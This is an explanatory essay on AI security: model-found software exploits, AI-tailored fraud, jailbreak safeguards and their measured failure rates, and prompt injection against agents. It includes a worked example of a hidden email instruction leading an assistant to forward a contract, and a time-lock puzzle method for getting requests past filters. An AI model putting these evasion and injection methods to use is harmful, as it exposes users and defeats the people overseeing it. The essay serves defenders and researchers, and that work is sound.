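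In July, Blazakis and colleagues published the two flaws and challenged others to exploit them. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes how Suiche gave the task to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The agent, which also wrote the account, worked for 43 hours over several days, while Suiche acted mainly as a reviewer. It learned to change a chosen value in the kernel's memory and confirmed the change in several ways, but it had not gained full control when the account was published.

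This is weak evidence about tagging, because the agent did most of its work in a virtual machine and Suiche lists several active protections but not tagging. The obstacles the agent met are more informative. It needed an address that the system randomises at every restart, and it could find a usable clue only on some restarts, but it could keep restarting the machine until it got lucky. It also could not directly rewrite the record of its own privileges, however many times it restarted, because the hardware kept that area of memory read-only. Another route failed because the kernel's important pointers carry cryptographic signatures.

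### Where defences held

Mythos Preview had similar trouble with Linux. Carlini and colleagues found many flaws in the kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer. But even after several thousand scans, the model could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. The researchers attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence.

By comparison, the model needed only several hours to find the 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD file server and build an exploit that could take over the server from anywhere on the internet. The kernel lacked address randomisation, and it had no stack canary at the point of attack because the compiler's setting protected only certain kinds of function. This is not a controlled experiment, since the flaws were different, but it suggests that ordinary mitigations still matter against a strong model. Carlini and colleagues add that a reader of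 the source code might have assumed the canary was there until an actual attempt showed otherwise.

The model's failure to take over Linux from outside does not establish a boundary, because it shows only what one model could do in April. The same model often took over Linux when it started from an ordinary account on the machine. OpenAI reports that, in expert-led assessments, GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards exploited previously unknown flaws in hardened browsers and operating systems.

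Controls justify more confidence when the system enforces them however hard the attacker works. Both Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe in full need a network-administration permission that most hardened machines do not give to ordinary users. If an operator withholds that permission, an attacker with the finished exploit cannot use it, however little it cost to develop. The attacker has to find a different flaw or a way to obtain the permission. Similarly, a model cannot attack a database over a network that the database is not connected to.

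Such controls often take little effort, because the operator only has to switch off something that nobody needs. They still depend on assumptions. A forgotten cable, a misconfigured firewall or an account with too many permissions can undo them, and an attacker can use a model to search for these mistakes too.

### Cheap search finds errors in boundaries

Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and common in firewalls and other equipment at the edge of a network. The flaw was in the code that acknowledges data arriving over TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, and it let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP. OpenBSD's users rely on strangers being unable to crash it with a few badly formed messages, and the flaw had made that assumption false for 27 years.

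Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but that figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, the average cost per finding was less than $500.

By making it easier to search for flaws, AI therefore also threatens boundaries, because attackers can find existing errors in them. Developers can correct these errors, which stops the old attacks on updated machines, and they can run the same search before releasing new code. The number of flaws left for attackers to find falls as long as developers remove them faster than new code adds them.

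It is much harder to restore the cost of an attack than to fix a bug, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Suppose a mitigation used to add 40 hours of tedious work to an exploit, which cost $4,000 at $100 an hour, and a model now does that work for $40. To bring the cost back to $4,000 with more of the same work, the designer would have to make the task a hundred times longer, or 4,000 hours for a person. That would probably make the software slow or very hard to maintain, and the next model might do the longer task for $40.

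A repair protects users only once they install it. When Carlini and colleagues published their report, the makers of the affected software had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Part of the delay was deliberate. To avoid overwhelming volunteers, people checked the most serious reports before sending them on. Finding flaws had become much cheaper, but checking and repairing them still took human time.

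Publishing a patch can also help attackers, since the difference between the old and new versions points to the flaw. Wijayadi and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks. Their agent exploited 2 of the programs when it saw only the old version, and 5 when it saw both. With so few tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain, but attackers have long studied patches in this way. A machine that receives updates once a year is now in more danger in the weeks after a patch is released than it was before, although the patch fully protects anyone who installs it that day.

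Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end. They compare models with fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software large numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers also worried people at first but are now a routine part of defence. The comparison is fair for software whose makers search for flaws and distribute repairs quickly, but less so for old devices whose manufacturers no longer issue updates.

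### Personalised deception

Some attacks need no software flaw because the attacker persuades a person to hand over a password or send money. Fraudsters once had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the message to one. If a generic e-mail costs a tenth of a cent to send and fools one recipient in 10,000, each victim costs $10. If an hour spent studying one person and writing to them costs $30 and works one time in ten, each victim costs $300. The tailored message would be worth the extra cost only when the target is rich or has access to something valuable.

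If a model can do the same research and writing for ten cents and is just as persuasive, each victim costs the attacker $1, which makes the tailored fraud cheaper than the mass mailing. In the formula F/N + m, the cost of attacking one more person, m, has fallen from $30 to ten cents, so people who were protected because they weren't worth an hour of a criminal's time lose that protection.

The argument omits the costs of getting accounts to send from and collecting the money without getting caught, which models reduce much less. People may also grow more suspicious of friendly messages containing many personal details, which would lower the success rate. But the conclusion holds even if the figures are far off. If the tailored message fooled only one person in 50, each victim would cost $5, half as much as with the mass mailing.

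Advice to look out for spelling mistakes and impersonal greetings relied on the effort it used to take to write fluent, well-researched messages. A passkey is a login method in which the customer's device holds a secret and uses it only with the website that registered it, so its protection does not depend on how convincing the message is. If a customer follows a link to a perfect copy of the bank's site, the device will not produce a login that works at the real one. The customer can still be talked into logging in to the real site and sending the money, so the bank also needs a delay or a limit on payments to new recipients.

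## Safeguards against misuse of AI models

People who use a language model to write exploits or fraudulent messages often use one hosted by its developer, so the developer can try to stop it from helping. Developers worry most about help with serious cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main safeguards are refusal training, classifiers and account bans.

### Refusals, classifiers and bans

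In refusal training, the developer gives the model many examples of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model tends to respond in the same way. Nothing in the program checks a request against a rule, so a request unlike the training examples may still get an answer, but an attacker has to spend time looking for such a request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

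A classifier is a separate model that reads a conversation and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model turns the list into a large set of example conversations, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's input. Another re-estimates the likelihood of harm after every word or word fragment of the answer and can stop the answer before it is finished.

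The developer chooses how suspicious a conversation must look before the classifiers block it. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests, such as those from chemistry students. An early version blocked too much legitimate use to be practical. An improved version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, the improved version stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

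Account bans work more slowly, because the developer must first search its records for signs of misuse and then close the accounts responsible. A ban cannot take back an answer, but it makes further attempts harder. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons broke GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. At 1.4%, about 50 independent attempts would give an even chance of success. If the developer closed each account after three suspicious attempts, the attacker would need about 17 accounts for those 50 attempts. Bans therefore work best where opening an account requires an identity check or a new payment card.

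All three safeguards can fail while working exactly as designed, so they are cost-raising defences.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works for only one question would be little help to a novice trying to build a weapon. The novice would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong.

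An attacker also has to develop a universal jailbreak only once. Suppose a project needs 200 forbidden answers, and an expert who charges $100 an hour needs two hours to find a separate jailbreak for each. Those jailbreaks cost $40,000 in total. A universal jailbreak that takes the same expert 20 hours costs $2,000, or $10 an answer. If the expert posts it online and 1,000 people use it, the development cost falls to $2 a person, and the later users need no skill. The model's developer can limit this reuse by finding and blocking the jailbreak before it spreads.

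A jailbreak may also worsen the answers the attacker gets. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

### Bounties

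For the first trial, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody succeeded, though some extracted part of the information. One apparent success was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a while after the classifier had triggered. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this fault.

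Later testers did find universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report results for four designs, though the questions and payments changed during the testing. Their table counts a jailbreak as "serious" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Time to find |
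|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for a universal one |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for a serious one |
| Version for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the serious one |

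The last design starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers inside the guarded model as it writes. The probe takes almost no compute to run and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The probe and classifier make less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do, which makes the classifier more useful as a second layer. The system refuses about one real request in 2,000.

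This design is probably the strongest of the four, but a single serious jailbreak is little evidence. If it were only as strong as the oldest design, testers would be expected to find 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The testers spent roughly 1,736 hours in total, but the one who succeeded needed only 30 hours, and an attacker may be as skilled as that tester. Bounties can also miss the best attackers. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

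HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news site, reports that a bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026. Soon after the launch, a well-known hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle because people use "jailbreak" for anything from one rude answer to a working weapon design. Anthropic has since published a draft scale of jailbreak severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

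### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to jailbreak them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. The improvement does not apply to everything a model refuses, since Davies reports that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

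The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that Davies and his team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This more recent figure does not show that progress has stopped, because the test covered a different subject and the testers' methods had improved. In February of that year, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

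The testers have advantages that most attackers lack. For a test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the safety monitor's reasoning. It also switched off some protections and enforcement during the test. Outsiders would probably need longer without this help, but they far outnumber the testers.

Expert hours are also becoming easier to replace with computing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that government testers built a system that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Developers now run such searches themselves. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 AI chip to look for universal jailbreaks, which would cost more than $700,000 at $1 an hour. An attacker can't easily spend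 that much, but needs to find only one jailbreak that the developer missed.

The cost of a universal jailbreak varies greatly between developers. Timm and colleagues estimated it at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 that an experienced tester had put together. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five subjects.

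| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5, an older model, also scored zero in both searches. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may have blocked that jailbreak before Timm and colleagues ran their test, but the results more likely differ because the researchers used only fixed attacks and deliberately left out methods that learn from the model's responses.

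### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading tests with fixed attacks can be. The researchers attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads and the system follows it as an instruction.

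The study used automated attacks that generate an input, score the result, keep what works and try again. It also included a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
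| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden test unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 95% for MELON |

Spotlighting, which marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it, had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. The results for MELON also show the value of the disclosure test, since the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how MELON worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

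On a subset of the defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude, much as Anderson did in 1972, that failed attacks cannot prove a defence is robust, so testers must try as hard as possible to break it.

The study does not show that all safeguards are equally weak. Its stated aim was to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that was, and the attackers had plenty of computing power. When attacking detectors, they also saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a company can withhold. Three of the four detectors were small models of an older type, and Anthropic's classifiers were not among the 12 defences tested. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

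Later work supports the warning about fixed tests. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a test in which an AI attacker sees the defender's responses and changes its approach from round to round. The attacker's first message succeeded only 0–1% of the time, so a developer who counted only that message would conclude that the defence was almost perfect. OpenAI now reruns old jailbreaks against each new model and adds new automated attacks, according to its safety report on GPT-6 Astra. The reruns catch old weaknesses that have returned, but only the new attacks provide evidence about an adaptive attacker.

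### Whether a filter could be a boundary

Better training might make filters much harder to evade, but two theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that it could make them boundaries.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theorem that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a forbidden way. A filter that has to judge computer code will therefore get some cases wrong. The theorem applies only to ideal computers with unlimited memory, so the paper adds an argument for real ones.

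Suppose a user and a model share a code in which "the cat sat down" stands for a forbidden sentence. A filter that must block every text with a forbidden meaning, but has no access to the code, has to block "the cat sat down". For any harmless sentence, some code gives it a forbidden meaning, so the filter must block everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the user might know how to decode anything.

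In practice, attackers have a limited choice of codes for hiding a harmful answer from a filter. A code that turned one particular innocent sentence into a weapon recipe would have to contain the recipe, so a user who could write it would not need the model. Real attackers have to use general codes that work on text they have not seen. The output of these codes often looks like noise, which a filter can block, though this also blocks some legitimate encoded data. However, a capable model might learn to hide an answer in ordinary prose.

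Glukhov and colleagues also describe attackers who ask for harmless pieces of a harmful task in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Even a filter that judged each piece perfectly would let every piece through. The attack still takes skill, because the attacker must know how to divide the task and combine the answers. None of these arguments depends on the filter being weaker than the model.

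*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) centres on how strong the filter is relative to the model. A developer usually wants a filter that takes much less compute to run than the model. The paper exploits this gap with a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can seal quickly but that takes a long calculation to open.

One way to build such a puzzle is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number each time. If the starting number is 2 and the divisor is 77, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on, and the tenth is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With a divisor hundreds of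 digits long, only the person who made the puzzle knows the factors. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

If a harmful request is inside such a puzzle, a model that runs long enough can open it, while a much faster filter sees only what looks like random data. Ball and colleagues prove that models exist for which no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof rests on these assumptions:

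- Time-lock puzzles exist. Cryptographers generally believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- The filter's designers can put questions to the model, but the filter cannot see inside it.
- Innocent prompts vary enough for a random-looking puzzle to pass as one of them.

A second theorem covers output filters. It describes harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it assumes that neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard that determines which answers are harmful.

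The theorems prove that such models exist, not that every model is one. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The "always" in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too strong. The article does report a practical demonstration, though, that got forbidden requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots by using a much simpler puzzle, which the chatbots could solve but the filters could not.

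A defender might change some of these assumptions. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle too, but it would roughly double the running cost, and the developer would have to be sure the filter itself was trustworthy. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal numbers, so the theorem about prompts does not cover it. But the probe is still a learned judgement that can be wrong, so it is not a boundary.

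A filter can be a boundary if it does not have to judge meaning. Glukhov and colleagues mention a system that may return only answers that people have approved in advance. For example, a museum could use a model to choose the best of 500 approved replies to a visitor's question. No wording of the question would produce a reply outside those 500, but the museum would lose most of what makes a language model useful.

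### What randomised smoothing guarantees

Some classifiers come with a mathematical guarantee. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, was first used for image classifiers, which can mistake one object for another after changes too small for a person to notice. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and the most common label becomes the output. A small change to the image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can barely change the vote.

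Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change the vote can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, it is 2.33, so R is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the image. In practice the program estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small, known chance of error.

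A similar method works for text. Suppose a filter judges a 100-word request by drawing five of its words at random, many times over, and voting on each draw. An attacker who replaces three words affects only the draws that include at least one of them. The chance that a draw misses all three is

(95 × 94 × 93) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 85.6%.

The attacker can therefore change at most 14.4% of the votes. If 70% of the votes were originally "harmful", at least 55.6% still will be, whichever three words the attacker replaces and however long they spend choosing them.

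The guarantee sets a boundary only for attackers who change at most three words, but a jailbreaker can rewrite the whole request. Allowing for more changes quickly weakens the guarantee. With 20 replaced words, about two-thirds of the draws would include at least one of them, enough to overturn any vote. The guarantee also covers only whether the verdict stays the same, not whether it is correct. If the filter classifies a dangerous request as harmless, the guarantee preserves that mistake. It is therefore much weaker than a promise that the model will give no harmful answer.

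### Withholding access

A developer can avoid judging requests by withholding the model from the public. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April because the model might find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. People without access cannot prompt the model, so they cannot jailbreak it. This sets a boundary against outsiders, assuming that nobody steals the weights and that the people with access neither misuse the model nor lose their passwords.

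The boundary protects only against misuse of one model, because attackers may be able to cause the same harm with another. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as capable at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Withholding a model therefore gives defenders some months to prepare, or longer if other developers also withhold theirs.

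Developers also lose customers and benefits by setting this boundary, so they look for compromises. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders and offers the rest to everyone. According to HEAL Security, Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, classifiers pass risky requests to a weaker model. Public users therefore have access to the stronger model, and only the classifiers block its most dangerous abilities, so for those abilities the defence again raises the cost of an attack rather than setting a boundary.

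### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that never learned a dangerous fact cannot reproduce it from memory. To test this idea in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of suspicious terms and then a classifier to remove documents about biological threats from the training data. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

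The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on texts about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on up to 300 million tokens (words and word fragments). This was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

That is a cost, and for the computing alone it is a low one. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the work comes to

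6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours and cost about $26 at $3 an hour. A model a hundred times larger would cost about $2,600. Collecting the text is probably harder, since 300 million tokens would fill more than 2,000 books.

But an attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool. The claim that the model lacks such knowledge is also true only if the filter caught every relevant document and the model cannot work out the rest from ordinary biology. Filtering seems less promising for preventing hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

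### Models that anyone can download

Data filtering is most valuable for open-weight models, because the other safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the classifiers, has no account that can be banned, and can make any number of attempts in private. They can also train the model to stop refusing. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Timm and colleagues wrote many of their test requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and chose open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused.

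Safeguards are also easier to repair on hosted models than on open-weight ones. When somebody finds a universal jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can update its classifiers, and the jailbreak may stop working for everyone who has it. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working, and an attacker has no reason to replace theirs.

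## Prompt injection and the permissions of AI agents

Refusals and classifiers defend against users who want harmful help. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and the attacker is someone whose text the model reads on the user's behalf. Suppose Helen runs the office of a building firm and has an AI assistant that can search, read and send her email. A stranger emails to ask about prices and adds a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the firm's latest contract to an outside address. When Helen asks for a summary of her new email, the assistant may write it and also send the stranger the contract.

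### One sequence of tokens

The assistant's program gives the model the developer's instructions, Helen's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. In December 2025 David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that this is the root cause of prompt injection. A parameterised query can keep commands separate from values, but a language model processes every token in the same way. The program can mark where the email begins and ends, but the markers are also tokens. A model may learn to ignore instructions between them, but nothing guarantees that it will.

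David C concludes that developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's confused compiler needed a better way to receive permissions, but David C thinks nobody can remove the confusion from a language model, so its owner has to limit what a confused model can do.

This is partly a forecast, and a future kind of model might process instructions and data separately. For present models, the evidence supports his view. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that current models keep no usable separation between instructions and data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably creates one. It also quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be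 fully 'solved'".

Some of David C's advice makes attacks harder. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to give priority to its real instructions. He is wary of filters that block known phrases and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

The rest of his advice is about limiting the damage. The designer should assume that an attacker can fool the model, work out the worst the attacker could then do with its tools, and restrict those tools with ordinary code. He takes one rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger isn't allowed to send messages from Helen's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's email shouldn't be allowed to either. He also recommends keeping logs, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the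 failed ones may be visible. He suggests that an organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have picked a bad use for a language model.

### Training the assistant to ignore planted instructions

Anthropic publishes test results for its models in system cards, the documents that accompany each release. According to the card for Claude Opus 5, the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resisting prompt injection. The figures below come from reports on several of these cards by Narisetty and colleagues, VentureBeat and The Decoder.

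| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a constrained environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extra safeguards | Graphical interface | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
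| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Only rows with the same test are comparable, and the setting matters a great deal. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment, but most attacks succeeded in another.

Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rates are lower, probably because some tasks were much harder to subvert than others. But the attacker's chance of success still rose from one in 21 with a single attempt to nearly two in three with a hundred, and a stranger can send Helen a hundred emails at almost no cost.

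Opus 5 is far better, and its record of zero successful attacks is good news for people who let a model browse the web for them. Anthropic tests its browser agent with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work, which is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. Even so, zero successes in 129 scenarios supports only the claim that the same attacker would succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios, with 95% confidence. The 2.0% rate in Gray Swan's test also matters when there are many targets. If that rate carried over to email, and an attacker sent 15 messages to each of 10,000 assistants, about 200 assistants would do what the attacker wanted.

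Other developers' models have also improved without becoming immune. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes an attack in which one model targeted Gemini Flash 3.6, protected by Google's additional defences, and adjusted its text based on the responses it got. The attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios with a budget of 25 queries, whereas an older automated attack succeeded in 2.

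A failed attack can also give a misleading impression of robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist injection, claims robustness only against attacks written without reference to the defended model. It also reports an adaptive attack, but in most cases the attacking software had no partial success to build on, so it could not improve. The paper does not count this as evidence for the defence, and says that robustness to adaptive injection "remains an open question". Nasr and colleagues had already defeated the 12 defences they attacked, so this is the right way to report such a result.

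### Taking away the power to send

The alternative limits what the model can do but leaves it as easy to fool as before. Before the assistant opens the stranger's email, the program around the model withdraws the tool for sending messages. If the hidden line fools the model into requesting that tool, the program blocks the request however the line is worded, and the contract stays in the mailbox.

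This is a boundary against everyone who can email Helen. It assumes that the program recognises outside text, withdraws the tool in time and leaves no other way to send data out. The last assumption is easy to get wrong. For example, a tool that fetches web pages can leak data, because the owner of a website sees every address that visitors request, and an injected instruction can make the model put Helen's account number in the address.

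*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines this idea exactly and verifies its consequences with a proof-checking program. The definition compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but whose model never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if an attacker who plants an instruction learns only what they could have learned by sending some email to the imaginary agent.

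Suppose Helen has told her AI assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who extracts the calendar with a planted instruction learns nothing they couldn't have learned by asking for a meeting. If the instruction also extracts a password-reset code from her mailbox, that is a leak, because no honest request would have produced the code.

Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if the program withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. Withdrawing them later isn't enough, because an assistant that reads the email and loses the sending tool two steps later can leak something in between. The proof covers any wording and any plan. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that the model doesn't use the secret to decide when to obey, and that the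 attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

This rule limits an assistant's usefulness, since the assistant can summarise a stranger's email but cannot answer it. Dongol notes that a program that refused every request would also count as secure, so a designer has to measure usefulness separately.

Helen could approve each outgoing message herself, but the program has to tie her approval to the exact recipient and text. If it records only that the assistant may now send one message, Dongol's analysis shows that a fooled model can use that permission to send something else before the approved reply goes out. Even when approval is tied to the exact message, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a draft can carry data in characters that don't appear on the screen, and that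 tired people approve things they shouldn't.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Helen's assistant would be more useful if it could read a stranger's email and still send something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collect six designs that aim to allow this without letting untrusted text trigger a consequential action. In one, a separate copy of the model reads each email and may answer only yes or no to a question such as whether the email contains an invoice. The program then forwards the emails marked "yes" to the accounts department. The sender of a malicious email can get it forwarded, which they could also have done by attaching an invoice, but the email can't affect how the assistant treats the others.

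CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the most developed of these designs. Suppose Helen asks her assistant to summarise the latest enquiry and send the summary to Tom in sales. As *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes the system, it works in four steps:

1. **Plan.** One model sees Helen's request and no email. It writes a short program that fixes which tools the assistant will use and in what order.
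2. **Read.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the enquiry and returns a summary. The hidden line may fool this model, but the only thing it can affect is the text of the summary.
3. **Label.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the summary with a label recording where the text came from and who may see it. The planning model never reads it.
4. **Check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. Here the recipient comes from Helen's own request, so the message can go.

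In simplified form, the plan looks like this:

```
email   = read_latest_enquiry()
summary = isolated_model("Summarise this enquiry", email)
send_message(to="Tom", body=summary)
```

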